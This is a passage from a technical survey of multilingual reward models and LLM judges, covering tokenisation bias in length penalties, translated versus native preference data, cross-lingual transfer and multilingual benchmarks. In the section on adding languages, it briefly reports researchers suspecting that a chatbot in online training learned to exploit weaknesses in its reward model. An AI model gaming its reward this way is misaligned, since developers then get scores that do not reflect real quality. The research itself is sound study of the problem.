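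If both answers are instead written in a language that needs 500 tokens for what English expresses in 200, the longer answer has 650 tokens. The penalties then differ by 0.15, and the better answer scores 0.05 lower than the other, even though their content and relative length haven't changed.

The better answer wins only if the tokenisation premium is below 1.67, because 0.001 × 60 × 1.67 is about 0.1. Serval's premiums for the Llama 3 tokeniser fall on both sides of that value.

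| Language | Premium | Tokens in shorter answer | Difference in penalty | Lead of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 200 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Chinese | 1.31 | 262 | 0.079 | 0.021 |
| French | 1.58 | 316 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Arabic | 1.73 | 346 | 0.104 | −0.004 |
| Hindi | 2.63 | 526 | 0.158 | −0.058 |
| Khmer | 8.50 | 1,700 | 0.510 | −0.410 |

A chatbot tuned with this penalty would learn to leave out more in Hindi than in English. In Khmer, the penalty would outweigh almost any improvement that requires a longer answer.

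#### Relative length

One way to avoid this is to penalise relative length, for example with a logarithm:

adjusted reward = reward − c × ln(number of tokens).

The two answers' penalties then differ by c × ln(1.3) in every language, because the tokenisation premium cancels out. Setting c to 0.23 reproduces the English penalty difference of 0.06, and the better answer leads by 0.04 in all six languages.

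The penalty per added token is smaller for longer answers. Lengthening a 20-token answer by 10 tokens adds 0.09 to the penalty, while lengthening a 500-token answer by 100 tokens adds only 0.04. Answers to simple questions may therefore be too terse, while long essays can ramble with little extra penalty.

#### Adjusting for each language

The alternative is to divide the number of tokens by the language's premium. The 500-token answer then counts as 200 and the 650-token answer as 260, so the same content gets the same penalty in each language, and the penalty still grows with every addition.

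However, the premium has to match the type of text. A Hindi answer that is mostly code takes nearly as many tokens as its English counterpart, so dividing its length by 2.63 would reduce the penalty far too much. Relative length avoids this problem because it compares the lengths of the two answers without adjusting them.

Translations of the same text are a better basis for adjusting length than the average length of answers in each language, because using the averages would build existing weaknesses into the correction. In PRIMEAPE, model answers appear to contain about 30% less content in Yoruba than in Hindi. If a developer treated the Yoruba average as normal, a Yoruba answer with as much content as the Hindi ones would count as 43% too long.

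Relative length is the safer default for choosing between answers to the same prompt in the same language. Dividing length by the premium makes more sense when the aim is to limit how much content an answer contains. Both methods correct the unit of length, but neither measures how strong the length bias is. To measure that, a developer would have to score concise and verbose versions of equally good answers in each language.

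### Removing the bias without removing information

Longer answers can win because they contain more information, and a correction for length should preserve that advantage. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of an answer into its amount of information and qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. In their tests with GPT-4 as the judge, repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Asking for more detail produced answers that won more often.

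To limit the effect of length, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer in the same length range, instead of using one fixed reference for each question. This method doesn't require a formula for the effect of length. A multilingual test would need separate length ranges for each language, and reference answers of several lengths in each.

Corrections for length bias can also be too strong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 and a verbose correct one of about 477. An unbiased model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the verbose one.

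All five models failed this test. An older one favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had chosen their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Adding a standard length penalty to a model that already penalises long answers would make its bias against them worse.

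Fein and colleagues instead change the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers h from which the last layer calculates the score. They average this state over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents verbosity. They then remove it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p,

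where p · h measures how far the state points in that direction. The last layer calculates the score from the corrected state. If that layer simply takes a weighted sum, with weights w, the correction subtracts (p · h) × (w · p) from the original score. The second factor is positive in a model that rewards verbosity and negative in one that penalises it, so the same procedure can correct either bias.

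In the experiments, the correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. It also did not significantly change accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. Fein and colleagues argue that length penalties are less reliable in this respect. Developers usually fit them to a trend across many prompts, and that trend may not hold when a system chooses among several answers to one prompt.

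The method looks promising for multilingual reward models because it does not count tokens, so its formula does not include the tokenisation premium. But it works across languages only if the network represents verbosity similarly in each. The mathematics problems were in English, but a developer could rebuild the direction from concise and verbose answers in Hindi, compare it with the English one, and check whether removing the English direction also closes the gap in Hindi.

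## Covering languages without local data

Most languages have few or no preference pairs that native speakers wrote and labelled. A developer who wants a reward model for Bengali can translate English pairs, have a language model write or label Bengali ones, or train on English pairs and rely on the model generalizing to Bengali.

### Translating English pairs

The developer machine-translates the prompt and both answers of an English pair, keeps the label, and trains on the result. This assumes that the better answer in English is still better after translation.

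Here is an invented pair for which that fails. A tenant asks for a one-sentence message to the landlord about a broken boiler.

- Chosen: "Could you please send someone to repair the boiler this week?"
- Rejected: "Could you please sends someone for repair the boiler this week?"

Suppose an English preference pair contains two versions of a message to a landlord, and the rejected one is worse only because of its grammar. A good translation program may turn both into the same correct German sentence, "Könnten Sie bitte diese Woche jemanden schicken, der den Heizkessel repariert?", leaving no difference for the label to record. Translation can also add a flaw. English "you" does not indicate formality, so the program may translate one answer with "Könntest du", which is too familiar for most landlords. If that happens to the chosen answer, the pair trains the reward model to prefer the worse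 one.

Even if the preference label is still correct after translation, both answers may have the unnatural phrasing of translated text. Such pairs give a reward model little training in telling natural German from stilted German. The questions also come from English speakers, so they rarely cover local matters, such as whether a German tenant may drill on a Sunday.

Filtering removes some of the damage done by translation, but it also leaves less data. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), quality checks cut a set of 200,000 preference pairs, translated into Hindi by a language model, to 100,000. *CAPO* (2025) instead trains on machine translations together with people's corrections of them. Such data can teach a model to recognise clumsy translation, but not to judge which of two fluent answers is more helpful.

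### Having a model write or label the pairs

A language model can do any of the jobs that people do in a native dataset. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, used models for nearly all of them to create pairs in 23 languages:

1. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and machine-translated them into 22 other languages.
2. Command, a model from the company Cohere that works best in English, answered in English. A translation program put its answers into the other languages.
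3. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered directly in each language.
4. An existing multilingual reward model chose the better of the two answers.

The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Dang and colleagues wanted this because it steers the chatbot away from text that sounds translated. But the translated answers came from the model with weaker multilingual skills, so the 91% does not show that the reward model penalized translated language itself.

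Machine labellers seem to favour translated-sounding text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o choose between a human-written text and the same text after machine translation into another language and back. They used 200 examples in each of 30 languages and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two texts changed. GPT-4o's bias towards the machine version was small in high-resource languages and much larger in low-resource ones. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested also preferred machine-translated Swedish sentences to human alternatives. A developer who uses a judge to label pairs may therefore teach the reward model the same bias, and the risk is greatest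 in the languages with the fewest human labels to check against.

#### Writing answers to order

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) avoided translation by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write everything. They started with 1,000 scoring guides from an earlier English project.

1. For each guide, Claude wrote five instructions in each of five languages: French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi.
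2. For each instruction, it wrote five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5.
3. The researchers paired the 5-point answer with each of the other four, and the 4-point answer with the 2-point one.

The researchers trained a family of judges called M-Prometheus on the resulting 10,000 pairs per language. Nobody compared the finished answers, so each label records only the quality that the researchers asked Claude for. The labels are right only if Claude can write a deliberately mediocre answer in Greek, for example, and the judges learn to spot real mistakes only if Claude's deliberate ones resemble them.

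#### Adding reasoning to existing labels

The multilingual evaluator *mR3* uses machine-written text to explain existing verdicts. Its developers gathered more than three million examples that already had a correct verdict, from sources such as arena votes, HelpSteer3-Preference and exam questions with answer keys. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then wrote the reasoning leading to each verdict. It did this in three setups, with the instructions and reasoning both in English, with only the instructions in the example's language, and with both in the example's language.

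The developers kept an example only if all three attempts reached the right verdict, and dropped those that a smaller model solved every time. From the 441,199 that remained, they chose 100,000 in 72 languages. The first filter protects quality, but it probably removes the most examples from languages in which GPT-OSS-120B reasons badly.

The finished evaluator still performed best when it reasoned in English. When it reasoned in the language of the example, native speakers rated its factual accuracy at 2.78 out of 3, compared with 2.06 for the model it started from.

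A model can also label pairs using preferences it learned in English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the implicit reward of a model tuned with DPO on English pairs to rank answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French. In *CroCo* (2026), the two answers in a pair can be in different languages.

### Training on English and relying on transfer

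The third option needs no preference data in the target language. The developer trains a reward model on English pairs and then uses it to score Korean answers. This can work because the underlying language model can already process Korean, so the English pairs only have to train it to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, using 86,000 English pairs from five datasets. They machine-translated the pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two models with 3 billion parameters. They measured pairwise accuracy on translations of RewardBench, an English test of reward models.

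The last column below leaves out RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and programming.

| Test language | Starting model | Trained on translated pairs | Trained on English pairs | English lead (points) | English lead without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Llama 3.2 | 75.0% | 79.3% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | Qwen2.5 | 75.5% | 78.1% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Italian | Llama 3.2 | 73.0% | 79.0% | 6.0 | 4.9 |
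| Italian | Qwen2.5 | 75.8% | 79.0% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Korean | Llama 3.2 | 67.3% | 71.6% | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Korean | Qwen2.5 | 68.5% | 72.8% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | Llama 3.2 | 65.6% | 70.2% | 4.6 | −2.8 |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5 | 69.4% | 72.2% | 2.8 | −1.8 |

The English-trained models were more accurate overall in all eight comparisons. In Chinese, their whole lead came from reasoning. On ordinary Chinese chat questions, they were 14.0 and 11.1 points less accurate than the models trained on Chinese translations.

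The Llama model trained on Chinese translations scored only 52.6% on reasoning, barely above chance, perhaps because the translation garbled code and formulas in the training pairs. The experiment compares English pairs only with machine translations of them, so it cannot show that English pairs are better than pairs that Chinese speakers wrote and labelled.

#### Why English might transfer well

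Hong and colleagues argue that training on English disturbs less of what the model already knows. To measure this, they fed each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded its final internal state for each. The five states form a table with five rows, whose singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, measure how far the rows spread out in independent directions. The researchers calculated

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅),

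where σ₁ is the largest value. If f is 1, all five states lie along a single line and the model has lost most of the distinctions between them. If f is 0.2, the lowest possible value, they are spread out evenly. The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original model, while the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1.

Preserving the original states helps only if they were good to begin with. As evidence that they were, Hong and colleagues compared the magnitudes of the vectors that represent tokens inside each model. The magnitudes are similar for English and other languages in Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, but differ clearly between languages in two models trained mainly on English.

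This explanation fits the accuracy figures, since the Llama models lost more of these distinctions and also lost more accuracy from non-English training, but it does not establish the cause. The Korean training data may have harmed the model because it was Korean, or because it was machine-translated and full of odd sentences. Repeating the measurement on a reward model trained on native Korean pairs would help separate these causes.

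Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to tune chatbots. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the Qwen model on those pairs with DPO. With the English-trained reward model, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by an average of 9.5 points over the four languages. In the worst case, the result was 1.5 points below that of the reward model trained on translations.

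### Do extra languages help?

Dang and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They tuned Aya 23 8B, a chatbot that covers 23 languages, on preference data in one language, five (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) or all 23. Most mixtures had 50,000 prompts in total, so adding languages left fewer prompts for each. One mixture had 230,000.

They also compared offline training (DPO on the finished pairs) with online training (REINFORCE Leave One Out, in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score).

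GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned chatbot with the original on 200 instructions in each of the 23 languages. Ties were allowed, so the tuned chatbot could win less than 50% of the comparisons and still win more often than it lost.

| Training | Languages | Prompts | Wins | Losses | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1 | 50,000 | 43.3% | 40.6% | 2.7 |
| Offline | 5 | 50,000 | 43.8% | 39.1% | 4.7 |
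| Offline | 23 | 50,000 | 47.0% | 37.1% | 9.9 |
| Offline | 23 | 230,000 | 50.2% | 39.0% | 11.2 |
| Online | 1 | 50,000 | 46.4% | 38.9% | 7.5 |
| Online | 5 | 50,000 | 54.4% | 35.8% | 18.6 |
| Online | 23 | 50,000 | 54.0% | 38.0% | 16.0 |
| Online | 23 | 230,000 | 53.4% | 37.0% | 16.4 |

The best result, a 54.4% win rate, came from online training in five languages. Expanding from English alone to five languages more than doubled the lead, but expanding to 23 added nothing further. The 18 languages not included in the five-language training also benefited, averaging a 54.9% win rate. Offline training improved more gradually, and its gains continued with more languages and data.

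More data did not help online training. In the run with 230,000 prompts, the chatbot got worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. More languages and prompts create more opportunities for this.

Hong and colleagues varied the language used to train the reward model, whereas Dang and colleagues used the same multilingual reward model in every run and varied the languages used to train the chatbot. A good English reward model may therefore be enough to score the answers, while the chatbot still benefits from training in several languages.

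Hong and colleagues' main result is the accuracy of reward models on translated pairs, while Dang and colleagues' is a chatbot's win rate as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Neither study used labels from native speakers, and Dang and colleagues' test set avoided instructions that refer to a particular culture or place, so neither could detect much benefit from local knowledge.

The language coverage of these studies also limits their conclusions. Hong and colleagues tested four languages with plenty of text online. Dang and colleagues included Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, but not Bengali, Urdu or any language of sub-Saharan Africa.

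#### Reward models trained on several languages

In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a mixture of languages, which Hong and colleagues did not do. The models score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues translated English training data into six languages, then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 solutions.

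When choosing among solutions from a Llama model, the reward model trained on all seven languages picked a correct one 44.8% of the time, averaged over those languages, compared with 43.6% for the English-trained model and 43.3% for models trained only on the language of the test. With the total amount of data fixed, accuracy stopped rising at about five languages. A mixture with 70% English also beat English alone. Extra languages helped only slightly here, perhaps because whether a calculation step is correct doesn't depend on the language.

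mR3 points the same way for general questions. On MM-Eval, a test in 18 languages that native speakers mostly wrote, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 86.1%. An evaluator from the same starting model, but trained only on English, scored 84.0%, slightly below the 84.3% of the starting model itself. The English-trained version had seen about 4,000 examples and mR3 100,000, so the gap reflects the amount of data as well as the language.

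### Native and translated data compared

Pombal and colleagues compared translated data with data written directly in the target language. They trained judges on the same English data, plus either its translation into French, Portuguese and Chinese or an equal amount of text Claude wrote in those languages. The last column shows how often the answer a judge picked from 30 candidates beat the chatbot's ordinary answer.

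| Added to the English data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | Win rate of picked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6% | 78.2% | 77.7% | 61.4% |
| Translations, 3 languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 77.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude's text, 3 languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| Claude's text, 5 languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 78.8% | 66.1% |

Translated data gave better results than Claude's text only on M-RewardBench, which is itself a translation of an English test. On MM-Eval, adding translations gave worse results than adding nothing. However, GPT-4 generated the English data that was translated, so the comparison partly reflects differences between GPT-4's and Claude's writing. Pombal and colleagues call Claude's text "natively multilingual", but no native speakers wrote or labelled it.

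Machine-translated tests can also make models look better than they are. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same reading questions in human and machine translation. The models answered 94.1% of questions correctly in human translation and 97.7% when a language model had translated them, close to their 98.8% in English. These models choose between fixed options and are not reward models, but the result is a reason for caution about Hong and colleagues' figures, which also come from a machine-translated test.

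#### Human labels

Guo and colleagues offer the closest comparison with labels from native speakers. They tuned four chatbots on their own dataset of cultural questions, CARE; on translations of two English datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca; and on the Chinese part of HelpSteer3-Preference. GPT-4o then rated the chatbots' answers to cultural questions from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings across the four chatbots.

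| Training pairs | Labels | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.27 | 3.84 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | Machine | 5.35 | 4.18 |
| OpenOrca, translated | Machine | 5.11 | 3.99 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Native speakers | 5.03 | – |
| CARE | Native speakers | 5.75 | 4.29 |

Native labels alone do not explain CARE's lead. HelpSteer3-Preference also has them, but in Chinese, training on it gave worse results than training on translated UltraFeedback or not training at all. Its Chinese pairs are about general topics, and there were only about 1,100 of them. In Arabic, training on translated UltraFeedback produced three quarters of the improvement that CARE did. A fairer test of the labels would have native speakers and a machine judge the same answers.

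Human labels did better in one comparison from mR3. The paper tuned the same chatbot with each of two evaluators, then measured its win rate against GPT-4.1 mini in 23 languages. The win rate rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 and to 47.0% with an NVIDIA evaluator trained on human labels from HelpSteer3-Preference. The NVIDIA evaluator is more than three times as large, which may account for the difference, and mR3 gave better results on mathematics and general knowledge.

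### Low-resource languages

Transfer from English is least certain in languages with little text online. *Relic* (2025) finds that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indian ones. Results can be modest even in larger languages. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained on English predicted Reddit users' preferences with only 57% to 68% accuracy when the text was translated into Korean, Thai or Chinese.

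Du and colleagues recently studied how much local data it takes to close the gap with English. They tuned current models on 24,000 examples, replacing some of the English examples with ones in another language. The table shows how far accuracy fell below English on matched questions.

| Starting model | Test language | English examples only | 2,000 local examples | 8,000 local examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
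| Qwen3.8 27B | Tamil | −19.6 points | −13.9 | −11.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Swahili | −11.9 | −9.2 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Vietnamese | −3.4 | −3.1 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tamil | −4.6 | −4.8 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Swahili | −6.5 | −6.7 | −6.0 |

The first 2,000 examples in Tamil or Swahili produced most of the improvement for Qwen3.8, while local examples made no difference for Gemma 4 beyond chance variation. Choosing Gemma 4 over Qwen3.8 improved Tamil results more than adding 8,000 Tamil examples did. If reward models behave the same way, a developer with a small budget should first compare starting models in the target language, then pay for a few thousand local pairs if the gap is still large.

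Whether English data helps in another language also depends on the task. English mathematics examples raised Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil mathematics from 55.7% to 84.3%, without any Tamil mathematics in the training data. English examples of toxic text did not improve its ability to recognise toxic text in Tamil. By contrast, *Pak3H* (2026), a paper on Urdu, cites earlier work in which preference tuning in English alone cut a small model's toxic output from 46.8% to 3.9%. A model may learn to avoid insults in every language without learning to recognise them in Tamil, which a reward model needs to do.

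English training can damage a skill that a model already has in another language. Du and colleagues added English examples of one task, judging whether a passage is relevant to a question, to Qwen3.8's training data. The model's accuracy on that task then fell from 93.7% to 67.0% in Tamil but stayed within three points of its earlier level in English, so testing only in English would have missed the damage.

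## How often reward models pick the better answer in each language

Researchers test a reward model on preference pairs with trusted labels and count how often it scores the preferred answer higher. This share is its pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. To compare languages, researchers need pairs in each one. Translating English pairs keeps the questions the same across languages, but translation may damage the text, and the questions are still ones that English speakers asked. Collecting new pairs in each language gives natural text and local questions, but the pairs may be harder in one language than in another.

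### An English test in 23 languages

M-RewardBench is a translation of RewardBench, an English test. It has 2,869 pairs per language: 1,430 on mathematics and programming, 736 on safety, 407 on difficult chat questions and 296 on ordinary chat. Its count of 23 languages appears to treat simplified and traditional Chinese as two, since the published results have a single figure for Chinese.

Gureja and colleagues translated the English pairs with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and then removed 116 of the 2,985 pairs, including a request for two words that rhyme with "moon" and some programming tasks.

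Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked whether the labels still held after translation by choosing between the translated answers in a sample of pairs. They agreed with the English label in 80% to 87% of cases. Most disagreements concerned safety, where annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels, which raised agreement to between 94% and 98%. The higher figures are not an independent check because they followed these discussions. No agreement figures are available for the other languages.

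#### The gap for each type of evaluator

Gureja and colleagues tested LLM judges, ordinary reward models and DPO-tuned models, all from 2024 or earlier. The judges' accuracy was an average of 3 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English, and at most 6 points lower. For both ordinary reward models and DPO-tuned models, the drop was more than 8 points on average and more than 13 in the worst case.

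The table shows the change from English, in points, for five of the ten best evaluators.

| Evaluator | Type | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Judge | −0.6 | −6.5 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
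| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO-tuned | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

The judges included much larger models than the other two groups, which explains part of the difference. But Gemma 2 is about the same size as the two reward models in the table and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary chat. Accuracy fell least on reasoning, probably because program code and formulas look much the same in every language.

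#### The languages with the lowest accuracy

Gureja and colleagues conclude that evaluators do better in languages with more data. They classify languages on a scale where class 5 has the most data. The table gives the average accuracy of the 23 evaluators in their full results for selected languages.

| Language | Script | Resource class | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Latin | 4 | 70.5% |
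| Indonesian | Latin | 3 | 68.6% |
| Romanian | Latin | 3 | 68.6% |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 3 | 68.4% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 5 | 67.4% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 3 | 66.1% |
| Turkish | Latin | 4 | 65.6% |
| Greek | Greek | 3 | 65.0% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 4 | 64.7% |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 3 | 64.4% |
| Persian | Arabic | 4 | 64.1% |

(The paper's text names Arabic as the lowest, at 62.8%, which its full results do not bear out.)

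Resource class predicts these figures poorly. Hindi and Persian are in a higher class than Romanian and Indonesian but score about four points lower. Script predicts the scores better, since most of the lowest-scoring languages, though not Turkish, use a script that few other languages in the test share.

These averages combine evaluators with very different scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. Tülu 2.5 13B, an ordinary reward model, scored 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, not far above guessing.

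An evaluator can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different verdicts on the same pairs. If it is right on 80% of the pairs in each language, its verdicts could differ on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. Gureja and colleagues found that no evaluator's verdicts in other languages fully matched its English ones, and that the most accurate evaluators were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but changed its verdicts more between languages. Most of the changes were on chat questions, which less often have a provably right answer.

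#### Judging translations

M-RewardBench also tests whether models can pick the better of two translations between English and German or Chinese. Human translators had already rated the translations. GPT-4o did best, with an average accuracy of 82.5%. For English into Chinese, it was right 98% of the time when the pair consisted of the best and worst of five translations, and 80% when both were of middling quality.

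### Pairs made for several languages

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) object in *MM-Eval* to testing with translated pairs, and describe M-RewardBench as naive machine translation. That description leaves out M-RewardBench's filtering and checks by native speakers. Their objection is still reasonable, because an evaluator may react to faults in the translation, and a translated English test has no questions about other languages.

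The MM-Eval test has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, though no part covers all 18. The last two columns show the accuracy of the best judge and the best ordinary reward model among twelve evaluators.

| Part | Languages | Pairs | What the pairs contain | GPT-4 | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 1,970 | Right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Chat | 7 | 444 | Replies that OpenAssistant volunteers ranked | 72.4% | 63.5% |
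| Linguistics | 6 | 450 | Answers about rhyme, alphabetical order and words that sound alike | 91.7% | 77.5% |
| Language mixing | 7 | 1,203 | Answers with and without stray foreign words | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| Safety | 10 | 914 | Refusals and harmful answers | 42.6% | 81.7% |

Skywork has the highest overall score, 76.2% to GPT-4's 74.6%, but only because of its safety score. Without safety, GPT-4 leads by almost eight points. Most evaluators scored near or below 50% on safety, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the refusal in only 7.8% of pairs. The twelve evaluators' overall scores average about 67%, although the paper reports 68.9%.

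Accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English by 12.8% on linguistics and 18.4% on safety, but higher on mathematics. Son and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to Qwen2.5-72B having written the solutions in the language of each question. Its wrong solutions are persuasive in English but often plainly wrong in a language it handles badly, which makes the pairs easier to judge. The same problem can affect any test whose answers a model writes in each language.

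MM-Eval also tests whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. A small Qwen model wrote 32 answers to each question in a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems, and each of five reward models picked the answer it rated highest. Reward models with higher MM-Eval scores picked more correct answers (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). RewardBench and M-RewardBench scores had almost no relation to the number of correct picks. This evidence is useful, but it comes from five models and one subject, and mathematics is also the largest part of MM-Eval.

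### The same answer in different languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when only the language changes. They had five models judge the reference answers from five datasets with parallel versions in different languages, covering 25 languages altogether. The models either marked each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5.

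Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They put the average at about 0.3, which is low, but the values in their results are lower, averaging 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

However, these kappa values make the judges look less consistent than they were. Every answer was a reference answer and therefore correct, so a good judge marks nearly all of them correct, which makes agreement by chance very high. The last column below uses each judge's accuracy and kappa to estimate how often it gave the same verdict in any two languages.

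| Judge | Task | Verdicts of "correct" | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reading questions | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study on summaries, but it changed its verdict between languages about five times as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on reading questions. Kappa is a poor way to compare judges on data this one-sided. The study also contains no wrong answers, so a judge that accepted every answer would look perfect. For the same reason, a low kappa does not mean the judge would rank a pair of answers wrongly.

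Verdicts in Spanish and German matched the English ones best, with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.61 on reading questions. Verdicts in Telugu and Arabic were among the worst matches. For Llama 3.3 on mathematics, the kappa between Telugu and English was 0.002, which is no better than chance.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade made it slightly more consistent, raising kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32.

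### Agreement with people in seven languages

Mikhailov and colleagues used PRIMEAPE to compare twelve judge models with human labels. Each judge chose answer A, answer B or a tie on each of the five criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 68.8% across the seven languages.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that ignores the answers is right 66.0% of the time. For each language and criterion, the rule always gives the label people used most often. The other eleven judges all did worse than the rule. It scores so well because 94.6% of safety judgments and 72.4% of truthfulness judgments are ties.

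Mikhailov and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of times the judge was right when it used the label) and recall (the share of pairs with that label that the judge labeled correctly).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, usually multiplied by 100. In English, people called 96.0% of pairs a tie on safety, so a judge that labels every pair a tie is 96.0% accurate. Its F1 is 0.98 for ties but 0 for the labels A and B, which gives a macro-F1 of about 33.

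By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4, GPT-5 46.8 and Qwen3-32B 46.5, while the rule scored 28.3. The judges can tell the three labels apart, but they call far fewer ties than people do.

| Language | Best judge | Its macro-F1 | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the rule | Average macro-F1, twelve judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5 | 83.1% | 60.7% | 52.0 |
| Urdu | Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 66.2% | 55.7% | 44.3 |
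| Yoruba | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7 | 73.2% | 69.4% | 31.4 |
| Spanish | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.1 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 37.4 |
| Norwegian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 65.6% | 64.1% | 35.1 |
| English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 59.3% | 65.4% | 32.2 |
| French | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.6 | 63.7% | 75.9% | 35.6 |

Reward models pick the better answer most often in Hindi, and English ranks sixth, which is close to the reverse of what the amount of training data would suggest. English has additional instructions in PRIMEAPE, but leaving them out hardly changes its average.

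The labels are a more likely cause. The Hindi annotators and the judges both seldom call ties, so they agree more often. The French annotators called nearly every pair a tie on naturalness, and no judge matched the rule there. The table therefore reflects annotators' habits as much as the judges' knowledge of each language.

Yoruba has the lowest average score, but its best score is the third highest. Missing verdicts, which macro-F1 counts as errors, pull the average down. Phi-4-mini gave a valid verdict only 1.9% of the time, and even Qwen3-32B did so only 73.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 always gave one.

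#### When judges agree with each other

The five best judges agreed more with each other (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict but the human label was different. In more than half of these, the judges picked a winner where the annotator had called a tie. Since a single annotator labelled each pair, some of these disagreements may be labelling mistakes, but the judges also share some tendencies.

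Combining judges therefore helps little. A majority vote of the five best scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

Judges also tended to favour whichever answer came first, and did so more strongly in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

### Agreement in ten Indian languages

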